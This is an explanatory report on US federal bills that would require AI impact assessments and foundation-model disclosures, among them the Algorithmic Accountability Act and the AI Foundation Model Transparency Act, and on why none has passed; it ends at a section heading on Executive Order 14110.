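# US federal bills for mandatory AI documentation and disclosure, and why none passed

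## Background: AI documentation, and how a federal duty is made

Since 2019, members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would make companies document their artificial intelligence (AI) systems and report on them to a regulator, the public or both. As of 6 December 2026, none has become law. The federal government has imposed one general reporting duty on developers of large AI models, which President Joe Biden created through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

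Most of the legislative history concerns two bills. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019, covers software that helps companies make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would require companies to study the software's effects and, in later versions, to send a summary to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, first introduced in 2023, covers foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. The bill would direct the FTC to write rules on what the models' developers must disclose.

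### Kinds of AI documentation

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 in *Datasheets for Datasets*, modeling it on the sheets that come with electronic components and state their operating limits. Whoever assembled the data answers questions about why they collected it, where it came from, what is missing from it, and which uses it does not suit.

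A model card describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to state a model's intended uses and report its test results separately for different groups, because a good average can hide a high error rate for a group such as older women. One of their sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs.

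The system card came later, because a product usually consists of more than one model, together with filters and rules about who may use it for what. In 2022, Meta published a system card for the ranking of Instagram's feed, and OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL-E 2. Developers now use the two names loosely, and one company's model card may contain much the same information as another's system card, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

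In these bills, an impact assessment is a company's continuing study of how an automated system performs and whom it harms, kept as a written record. The term comes from environmental law, which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 2018, Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, adapted the idea to algorithms that public agencies use. If an employer screens job applications with a tool built on a general-purpose language model, the developer's model card may report how the model does on standard tests, but it will not show whether the employer's tool turns away qualified applicants over fifty. Finding that out requires studying the tool in use. This is roughly why Congress has had separate bills on automated decisions and on foundation models.

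A law on documentation also has to settle who receives the document. A company can be frank in a record it keeps in its own files, but outsiders see that record only if an investigator or a court demands it. A regulator can receive trade secrets and security details that a company would never publish, but the report does little good if the agency lacks the staff to read it. Publication lets researchers and customers check a company's claims, but it also gives the company a reason to write cautiously. Sponsors have combined these options. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would direct some information only to the FTC and some to the public, and would let a company comply by putting the required facts in a model card or system card.

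Federal law does not currently require such cards. In December 2025, after reports that chatbots had encouraged self-harm among children, Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons, two from each party, wrote to eight AI companies asking them to commit to timely, consistent disclosure. They called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" in the letter, which Britt's office (2025) published in *Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies to Improve Transparency*. The comparison is only partly accurate, because federal law requires nutrition labels on most packaged food, and a regulator sets the layout and the list of nutrients so that shoppers can compare products. AI developers choose their own tests, headings and publication dates.

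### How a bill passes or lapses

A new bill gets a number, beginning with "H.R." in the House of Representatives or "S." in the Senate, and is referred to the committee that handles its subject. For the bills discussed here, those committees have been the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair does not have to do either, and most bills go no further than referral.

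In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills reach the floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. The minority has little control over the calendar. In 2026 some House Democrats, who could not schedule a vote themselves, called on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

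Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can hold up a measure that the other 59 support. The Senate can skip the usual steps when no member objects, but this works only for uncontroversial bills. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the new Senate, so a bill that every Democrat supports would still need four Republican votes to end debate.

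Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A bill that passes one chamber may still not become law. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed that as its status in August.

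A bill must complete all of this within a single two-year Congress. Otherwise it lapses, and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, with a new number, that starts again at referral. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

Most federal bills fail. Congress enacted 344 laws in 2019–2020, 365 in 2021–2022 and 274 in 2023–2024, about 2% of the roughly 14,000 to 16,000 bills introduced in each period. The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act have been introduced under a total of ten bill numbers. If each of the ten bills had an independent 2% chance of becoming law, the probability that all would fail would be about 82%. The real figure is probably higher, since the House and Senate versions of a bill tend to fail together. That none passed is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation, whether lobbying,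 partisanship or flaws in the drafting.

The 2% figure understates the odds for a bill with serious backing, because members introduce many bills to state a position, with no expectation of a vote. Congress also folds the text of small bills into large ones that it has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, so the text of a small bill can become law even though the bill itself never advances. Trackers can make a bill's odds look better than they are. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, marks a newly introduced bill as having made "25% progression", which measures procedural stages, not the chance of enactment.

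### What the FTC, NIST and a president can do

The FTC already has some power over AI companies. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC can investigate suspected violations, demand documents and sue. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But a subpoena applies to one company in one investigation, and creates no standing duty for the industry to keep or publish records. The FTC could charge a developer with deception for putting false test results in a model card, but no general federal rule requires developers to publish one.

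A statute could change that by ordering the FTC to write a rule. The 2026 foundation-model bill shows the usual sequence. The FTC would have a year from enactment to issue regulations, after public comment, and they would apply 90 days later, so companies might not have to comply for about fifteen months. The bill would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, which would let the FTC seek civil penalties for a first offense. It can generally do that only when a company has broken a specific rule, and the penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. The text in Bill Sponsor would also extend the FTC's reach to nonprofit organizations and telecommunications carriers, most of which fall outside its ordinary jurisdiction.

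The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, has no comparable power. It publishes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023, sets out how an organization might identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, and a company may ignore it without penalty. Congress can still give such guidance some legal weight by referring to it in a statute. The 2026 bill, among other disclosures, would require developers to describe their efforts to align with NIST's framework or certain alternatives, but would not require them to follow the framework.

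An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. A president can issue an order faster than Congress can pass a bill, because an order doesn't need a committee or 60 Senate votes. A later president can also revoke it without Congress, as Trump did on the first day of his second term.

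A statute stays in force until Congress repeals or replaces it, and repeal faces the same obstacles as passage, including the Senate threshold that has made disclosure bills hard to pass. But an agency can still give enforcement low priority, and the FTC's current leadership works closely with the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026.

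### The proposals and their last recorded steps

| Proposal | Date | Number | Lead sponsors | Recipient of the information | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 | April 2019 | S. 1108; H.R. 2231 | Sens. Ron Wyden and Cory Booker; Rep. Yvette Clarke | Company's own files; publication optional | Committee referral in both chambers, April 2019 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | February 2022 | S. 3572; H.R. 6580 | Wyden and Booker; Clarke | FTC, with limited publication | Committee referral in both chambers, February 2022 |
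| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 | 21 September 2023 | S. 2892; H.R. 5628 | Wyden and Booker; Clarke | FTC, with limited publication | Referral to Senate committee, 21 September 2023, and to House subcommittee, 22 September 2023 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 | 25 June 2025 (Senate); 19 September 2025 (House) | S. 2164; H.R. 5511 | Wyden; Clarke | FTC, with limited publication | Committee referral on the day of introduction in each chamber |
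| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 | December 2023 | H.R. 6881 | Reps. Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo | FTC and the public | Committee referral, December 2023 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026 | 26 March 2026 | H.R. 8094 | Reps. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs | FTC and the public | Committee referral, 26 March 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | E.O. 14110 | President Joe Biden | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | Revocation by President Donald Trump, 20 January 2025 |

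None of the bills has a recorded markup. The furthest any of them got was a routine referral from the full House committee to a subcommittee in 2023, which LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) dates to the day after the bill's introduction.

The two bills from the current Congress could have advanced since. At the start of September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action after referral for the Senate version, and LegiScan listed none for the House version either. In June, LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the March referral as the latest action on the foundation-model bill.

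The bills differ more in their sponsors than in their outcomes. The Algorithmic Accountability Act has remained a Democratic bill. Its Senate version had twelve sponsors in 2023 and eight in 2025, none of them Republican. In the House, GovInfo's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists Clarke and 14 colleagues as sponsors at introduction. The 2025 House version had 31 sponsors by the end of August 2026, though some may have joined after introduction. The foundation-model bill began with two Democratic sponsors and gained a Republican, Lawler of New York, when Beyer reintroduced it in 2026.

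Newer proposals have come from both parties. In July 2026, House members introduced a bill to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader package called the Great American AI Act. In September, the four senators who had written to the companies about nutrition labels proposed a bill of their own. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A release carried by Targeted News Service calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. This bill and the 2025 and 2026 bills in the table will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

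## The Algorithmic Accountability Act: impact assessments reported to the FTC

Wyden, Booker and Clarke have revised the Algorithmic Accountability Act considerably since 2019. The 2023 Senate text sets out in full the duty to assess automated systems and report on them, and the 2025 Senate text repeats it almost word for word.

### Who must comply

The bill would cover a company that uses an automated decision system to make critical decisions if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts or more than $250 million in equity value. A smaller company would also be covered if it uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to develop or run such systems, or if it is substantially owned or controlled by a company that meets one of these tests. Suppliers would face lower thresholds of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity if they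 expect a large company to use their software for critical decisions. A company that drops below its threshold would have to keep complying for three years.

A critical decision is one that significantly affects whether, at what cost or on what terms a person gets education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable services by rule. The type of software hardly matters. A spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants would count as much as a large language model, because employers base decisions on the output of both.

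The bill covers only companies within the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction, which excludes banks, most nonprofits and government agencies. A mortgage company would have to assess its lending software, but a bank making the same kind of loan would not. Most American hospitals are nonprofit or public, so the bill would not cover them either. *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Mökander, Juneja and colleagues, 2022) criticized the exclusion of public agencies in particular, because local governments use similar tools to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect or abuse.

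### A worked example: hiring software

Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in annual sales wants to license résumé-screening software from a vendor with $8 million in annual receipts. Hiring is a critical decision, so the retailer must comply. The vendor must comply too, since it exceeds the supplier threshold and the bill treats offering software for sale as deploying it. The retailer must also tell the vendor that it is a covered entity.

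The vendor would assess its software, and the retailer would assess its whole hiring process, including what its recruiters do with the scores. Before switching to the software, the retailer would describe how recruiters currently screen applications, what is known to go wrong, and what it expects to gain. It would define successful performance and test for it. As far as possible, it would also consult employees and outsiders, such as advocates for older workers, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

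Both companies would have to document where the data came from, whether the people in it consented, and how well it represents the people the software will evaluate. They would also have to assess privacy risks, including how long they keep personal information, and whether applicants are told about the software, can opt out, or can contest a rejection. The bill does not give applicants a right to notice, an opt-out, or an appeal, so a retailer that offers no appeal could comply by recording that fact.

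Once the software is in use, the retailer would compare its results with the earlier tests and look for differences by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, where it has the information. If the software advanced 30% of applicants under forty but only 18% of those over fifty, the retailer would have to record the gap and try to reduce it. If it left the gap in place, it would have to document a compelling, non-discriminatory need that justified doing so and explain why it could not meet that need in another way.

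Each company would send the FTC a summary report before deployment and another every year. The reports would include test results, differences between groups, data sources, likely harms and the steps taken against them. If a company leaves a harm in place, it would have to explain why in the full assessment, but the bill does not require that explanation in the summary report. The FTC could require it by rule, or demand the full record in an investigation. Companies would have to keep that record for three years after they stop using or selling the software.

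The public would see much less. The FTC would run a searchable online repository, updated every quarter, and publish a yearly report on general trends. A rejected 55-year-old applicant could look up the retailer and learn that it uses software in hiring, where the data came from as far as the retailer could say, and what types of measures it uses to judge the software's performance. The entry would link to the retailer's appeals page if it had one. The repository would not show the results of those measures, such as the 30% and 18% figures.

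A smaller vendor with $3 million in receipts, a $10 million valuation and data on 200,000 applicants would be exempt, though it could file with the FTC voluntarily. The retailer would still have to report, but it might know little about how the vendor built the software. The bill lets a company leave part of an assessment undone if it lacks information from another developer, provided it records this.

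### Enforcement and timetable

The FTC would enforce the rules and could seek civil penalties for a first violation. State attorneys general and other state-authorized officials could also sue on behalf of residents, but a rejected applicant could not sue under the bill. The bill would require the FTC to hire at least 50 people for a new Bureau of Technology and allow it to add 25 enforcement staff, but Congress would have to fund the hiring separately.

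The FTC would have two years from enactment to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law in January 2027, companies might not have to comply until January 2031. The repository would open by about July 2031, and the first yearly report would be due by January 2032. Even if Congress had enacted the 2023 version the day it was introduced, companies might not have had to comply until September 2027.

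### How the versions differ

The 2019 bill did not require companies to report to the FTC, and it left publication of the assessments to each company's "sole discretion." The FTC could have learned a company's findings only by asking for them. In his statement to the Senate, Wyden (2019) described four components, none of which was disclosure: assessments of sensitive algorithms, a review of their effects on matters such as fairness and privacy, a separate evaluation of how companies protect personal information, and a duty to correct any problems found.

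The sponsors rewrote the bill after consulting dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Representative Yvette Clarke, 2022). The new version clarified which companies and systems it covered and added the repository and the 75 staff. *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back. Here's what's in it* (Tech Brew, 2022) also highlighted the duty to describe the manual process that a system replaces. The bill grew from 15 pages to about 50. The 2023 version kept the basic design, and its sponsors stressed that it would apply to generative AI that companies used for critical decisions.

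| Feature | 2019 | 2022, 2023 and Senate 2025 | House 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" systems, defined partly by the data they use | Any software used for critical decisions | "Covered algorithms" that use AI or similar techniques |
| Study of the process being replaced | Not required | Required | Required |
| Report to the FTC | None | Before deployment and every year | Before deployment and every year |
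| Public information | At the company's discretion | FTC repository and yearly report | FTC repository and yearly report |

The two 2025 bills have the same size thresholds but define the technology differently. The House bill refers to a "covered algorithm," which Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments* summarizes as a process using machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques. This could make the House bill narrower. The Senate bill would cover a landlord's software that rejects everyone below a fixed credit score, but such a simple rule might not count as a "similar" technique under the House bill. The House definition expressly includes software that ranks information or helps a person decide, so a landlord could not avoid the duty just by having an employee approve an AI system's recommendations.

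### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that software can discriminate as people do, but in ways that are harder to notice. Wyden argued that people write the software and supply its data, so their biases can carry over into its decisions. Booker described how his family overcame housing discrimination in 1969 with the help of local advocates and federal law. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2019), Booker warned that families might now never learn of some homes, jobs or loans because of biased algorithms.

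Clarke has argued that algorithms should have no exemption from anti-discrimination law. The law gives them none, since an employer or landlord remains responsible for a discriminatory decision made with software. Her argument is stronger as a point about evidence, because a person or regulator who does not know that software was involved will have trouble proving that it discriminated.

The sponsors cited two cases in their 2019 press release, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. lawmakers propose bill to fight bias in tech companies' algorithms*. Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool after finding it biased against women, and the US government had charged Facebook with letting advertisers discriminate by race in housing. The Amazon case shows that a company's own testing can find a serious problem, but the 2019 bill would not have required Amazon to tell anyone. The later versions also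 require no report on a tool that a company drops before deployment.

The sponsors' summary of the 2023 bill gave two more examples. One system denied patients pain medication because it counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. The other example was a lawsuit alleging that tenant-screening software disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it ignored their housing vouchers. The bill fits both cases fairly well, because a review of the data might have exposed the pet prescriptions and a comparison between groups might have revealed any disparity in rejections.

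Some of the sponsors' other examples fit less well. Wyden spoke in 2019 of algorithms that help send people to jail, and Clarke made a similar point about prison in 2022. But the later bills do not include criminal justice in their list of critical decisions, and the FTC has no jurisdiction over courts or police departments. Booker cited facial recognition with higher error rates for people with darker skin (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The bill would apply to that technology only where a covered company used it for something like hiring or housing.

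The sponsors also presented the bill as a restrained alternative to new agencies, "burdensome licensing regimes" and broad new liability. That is mostly accurate. A company would have to file a report before using a new system, but it would not have to wait for the FTC's approval. The Bureau of Technology would be a new office inside an existing agency. But companies would face penalties and state lawsuits for breaking rules that do not exist today.

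### Objections to the bill

The most detailed early criticism came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of data and AI. New (2019) argued in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the bill held algorithms to a higher standard than people. He wrote that decisions that could seriously harm someone should be treated the same whether a person or a machine made them, and that regulating only machines would discourage companies from using AI that might make better decisions.

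The later requirement to study the existing process answers part of this. A retailer could show that its recruiters had been turning away older applicants at a higher rate than the new software did. Mökander and colleagues considered this comparison one of the bill's main strengths, since human judgment also has biases. But the retailer would have to make the comparison only when it introduced the software, and a competitor that kept its recruiters would never have to examine their decisions. The bill therefore does not require companies to test human decisions as thoroughly as automated ones, though there is a reasonable case for some difference, because one flawed program can affect applicants at many companies at once.

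New also objected that the definition of a high-risk system was too broad. A clothing retailer that used data on customers' gender to allocate floor space could have had to assess that system. The critical-decision test, which the sponsors adopted in 2022, largely fixes this, because floor space does not affect anyone's access to work, housing or credit. The categories are still broad. "Workers management" could include software that assigns shifts, and companies would have to wait for the FTC's rules to know what some of the terms cover.

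The later bills only partly address New's objection about software updates. Developers change their products constantly, and New thought it unworkable to require a fresh assessment for every minor change. The bills call for ongoing assessment with yearly reports, and they direct the FTC to consider which tests are possible at each stage of development. But they do not define when an updated system becomes a "new" one that needs another report before deployment.

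New wanted more public disclosure than the sponsors did. He thought companies should publish their assessments, with trade secrets removed, so that groups such as Consumer Reports could explain them to the public. He preferred a voluntary system, in which companies that met FTC guidelines would get perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix a harmful product before enforcement. That would reward careful companies, but it would appeal least to companies with a lot to hide.

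Both supporters and critics have seen limits in letting companies assess themselves. When Color of Change, a civil rights group, endorsed the 2022 bill, its vice president Arisha Hatch called companies' own audits "a first step." The bill mentions independent auditing as one way to consult outsiders, but does not require it. Mökander and colleagues pointed out that a company could choose a convenient definition of performance. For example, a lender might approve the same share of applicants from every group while offering some groups smaller loans. It could also stop collecting demographic data to avoid the comparison.

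One of Booker's examples, hospital software that understated the health needs of Black patients, illustrates the problem. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the software predicted patients' future costs and used cost as a stand-in for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underrated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A company that defined performance as accuracy in predicting costs could have reported almost no racial difference.

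Mökander and colleagues also worried about the phrase "to the extent possible," which qualifies many of the bill's requirements. The bill partly addresses this by making companies send the FTC a list of the steps they could not complete, with reasons. A company that left out the comparison between groups would therefore have to say so. Whether the FTC would challenge a poor excuse depends on staffing. If 10,000 companies each filed one report a year, 75 employees working only on reviews would have about 133 reports each.

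Mökander and colleagues compared the bill with the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal and is now law. They preferred the American bill's focus on decisions to the EU's focus on "high-risk AI systems," because focusing on decisions avoids arguments about what counts as AI. But they preferred the EU's treatment of small companies, which must meet the same requirements as larger ones, though they receive help with compliance. They also found the European text more specific about how oversight would work. They judged the American bill pragmatic but "too modest," and thought it unlikely to advance because the parties wanted different things from technology regulation.

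### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

Algorithm assessments came closest to enactment as part of a different bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, a bipartisan proposal for a national privacy law. Section 207 would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required two kinds of assessment. Companies would have had to evaluate the design of certain algorithms before deployment, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explained, and large data holders would have had to assess potentially harmful algorithms every year. Both assessments would have gone to the FTC.

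The yearly duty would have covered fewer companies than the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) described large data holders as companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and either data on more than five million people or sensitive data on more than 200,000. The $2 billion retailer in the earlier example might have met that test because of its customer records, but the $8 million software vendor would not have.

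On 20 July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. The two opponents were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Díaz Barragán, both California Democrats (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee*). They probably did not object to algorithm assessments as such, since Barragán cosponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and 2025, and Eshoo cosponsored the first foundation-model bill. Eshoo's main concern was that the privacy bill would override stronger protections in California.

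Disagreements over preemption and over whether individuals should be able to sue had helped block earlier privacy bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) describes the bill's compromises on both issues. The compromises satisfied the committee, but House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California did not bring the bill to a vote. She said in September 2022 that it did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's laws. Senate Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell had her own privacy bill and opposed several of the House bill's provisions, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. The House bill lapsed in January 2023.

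The committee vote is still the best evidence that Republicans could accept mandatory algorithm assessments, since every Republican who voted supported the privacy bill. But they might not have supported the assessments alone. That bill also gave them a national standard that would have displaced many state laws, whereas the Algorithmic Accountability Act expressly leaves state and local laws in place.

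In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, released a draft of a new privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It again banned discriminatory uses of data and required assessments of algorithms. A House subcommittee approved a version in May, but the draft released in June omitted both provisions, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. House Republican leaders opposed the bill even without those provisions. The full committee canceled its markup on 27 June, shortly before it was due to begin, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

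## Disclosure about foundation models: a House bill and Executive Order 14110

The Algorithmic Accountability Act deals mainly with companies that use software to make decisions, while the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act and Executive Order 14110 deal with developers of the large models that much of this software now runs on.

### Which developers the bill would cover

In both versions of the bill, a foundation model usually has at least a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Under the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), a developer would have had to comply if its model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. A thousand people making four requests a day would exceed the second threshold. The model also had to be good at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security,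 the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would be, so the bill would not have covered a popular but harmless model.

The 2026 bill made risk one of four separate tests. A developer would have to comply if its model had more than 10 million monthly users, had more than 10 million monthly downloads, took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, public health, consumer protection or civil rights.

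People who reach the model through another company's product count as users. If a developer's own chatbot has 4 million monthly users and other companies' apps built on the same model have another 8 million, the developer would have to comply because the total is 12 million.

The new user threshold is 333 times the old one, which fits the sponsors' stated aim of protecting small developers. The risk test works against that aim because it has no minimum size. A developer with 5,000 users could be covered if its model might pose a significant risk to civil rights, and it might not know it was covered until the FTC said so. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the FTC to notify developers that they are covered at least 14 days before taking enforcement action. Small businesses and companies less than a year old would also get three months without penalties.

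The 2023 bill only required the FTC to consider different rules for open-source models. The 2026 bill exempts any "fully open-source" model but does not define the term. Many developers let anyone download a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it, but keep the training data and code private. The download test suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover at least some of these models, since the test would have little purpose if every downloadable model were exempt.

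### What developers would disclose

The developer with 12 million users would have to summarize where its training data came from, how it collected the data, and whether it keeps what people type into the chatbot. It would also have to describe the data's size and makeup, the model's intended uses and known limits, the date the model's knowledge ends, and how the developer handles harmful incidents. Finally, it would have to report the computing power used to train and run the model.

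The bill would also require developers to publish test results and their models' precautions on risky subjects, including medical questions, weapons, cybersecurity, elections, lending and hiring. Developers could run the tests themselves and would not have to reach any particular score. A developer whose model answered medical questions badly could comply by publishing the results.

For most information, the FTC would decide whether it goes to the public or only to the agency. Developers would post the public information on their websites in language consumers can understand, and the FTC would put similar information on a central page in a machine-readable format. Personal data and details that could help hackers would go only to the FTC.

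A central page could make models easier to compare than today's voluntary model and system cards do. The 2026 bill would newly let developers comply through such a card, which could reduce that benefit unless the FTC also specifies which tests and headings the cards must contain. The option is attractive to developers because most of the large ones already publish cards.

Developers could redact details to protect security or public safety, or to comply with another federal law, but they would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. The right to redact would also cover what they send the FTC, so the agency might not receive some of the security information that the bill would let it keep confidential.

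| Feature | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | 10 million monthly users or downloads, or 10^26 training operations |
| Risk test | Required in addition to the size test | Sufficient by itself |
| List of disclosures | FTC must consider each item | FTC must require each item |
| Copyright | FTC must consider information that helps copyright owners | Not mentioned |
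| Open-source models | FTC must consider separate rules | "Fully open-source" models exempt |
| Model or system card | No provision | Can satisfy some or all of the duty |
| Redactions | No provision | Allowed for security, public safety or compliance with federal law |
| FTC's deadline for rules | 9 months | 1 year |
| Funding for the FTC | $10 million authorized for 2025, then $3 million a year | None authorized |

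Only the FTC could enforce either version. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, by contrast, would also let state officials sue.

### The sponsors' case

Representative Don Beyer has called foundation models a "black box" and argued that people need to know how developers build them to decide when to trust them. He cited biased models that lead to rejected loan applications or bad medical decisions, in the statement reprinted in Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023). Eshoo added that the FTC needed the information to protect consumers.

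Disclosure would help with only part of this. A summary of the training data might show that a model was trained on few medical records of older patients, which would be a good reason for a hospital to test it carefully. It would not explain why the model gave a patient a particular answer, which developers often can't explain either.

The 2026 sponsors put more weight on public trust and international competition. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that trust would decide the global AI race. Mike Lawler, the bill's first Republican sponsor, said that transparency would help the United States lead while protecting consumers and national security. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists endorsements from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mental Health America and the advocacy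 group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Copyright was much more prominent in 2023. The first bill cited three lawsuits over AI training and described transparency as a way to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Five days after the bill was introduced, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles (Nextgov's *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material*). In May 2024, Beyer urged the House to take up the bill after the actress Scarlett Johansson questioned whether OpenAI had used her voice without permission (Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Bill Would Answer Questions About Possible Use Of Scarlett Johansson’s Voice* (2024)). OpenAI said it had used another actress. The bill might have helped settle the matter, but only if the FTC had required developers to identify individual recordings or performers.

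The 2026 sponsors still say the bill would help artists and creators, but its text never mentions copyright, and the Copyright Office is no longer among the agencies the FTC must consult. A novelist might learn from a developer's summary that its model was trained on "published books" but not whether hers were among them.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers compete partly through how they choose and prepare training data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide to a state law on training-data disclosure, compares this information to a "secret recipe." Elon Musk's xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that its datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public," according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Developers could raise the same objection to the House bill, which would also require a public summary of training data.

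Beyer responds that developers should not have to give away their "secret sauce," but that the public can still have some insight into how they train and test their models. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), he said the sponsors had consulted the companies and tried to minimize objections. The bill's text partly supports him, since it asks for a summary of data sources and a "broad description" of the data, and doesn't require developers to publish their code or weights.

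But the permitted redactions do not include trade secrets. The exception for complying with federal law probably would not cover them, because federal trade-secret law punishes theft and does not stop a company from publishing its own secrets. Their protection would therefore depend largely on how much detail the FTC considered "sufficient" in a summary.

An advantage of leaving out a trade-secret exception is that developers can't use it to withhold safety information. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticized bills in four states for letting developers redact whatever they considered a trade secret, with weak checks on whether the claim was valid. For example, a developer that invented a safety test competitors could easily copy might redact the whole description, and outsiders could not judge whether the test was any good. He proposed that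 developers should have to disclose even trade secrets when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

The House bill's stricter approach carries some constitutional risk. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy could count as taking property. Data the company submitted without such a promise did not have the same protection. A developer might argue that it had invested in its datasets expecting to keep them secret. The FTC could reduce the risk by asking for general summaries, though these would be less useful to researchers.

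Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation." The bill would not create a new right to sue, but better information about training data could help copyright owners decide whether to enforce their existing rights, and in 2023 the sponsors considered that a benefit.

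The 2023 bill had four Democratic cosponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). A second Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, joined the 2026 bill a week after its introduction. At the end of August, LegiScan listed no action after the March referral.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

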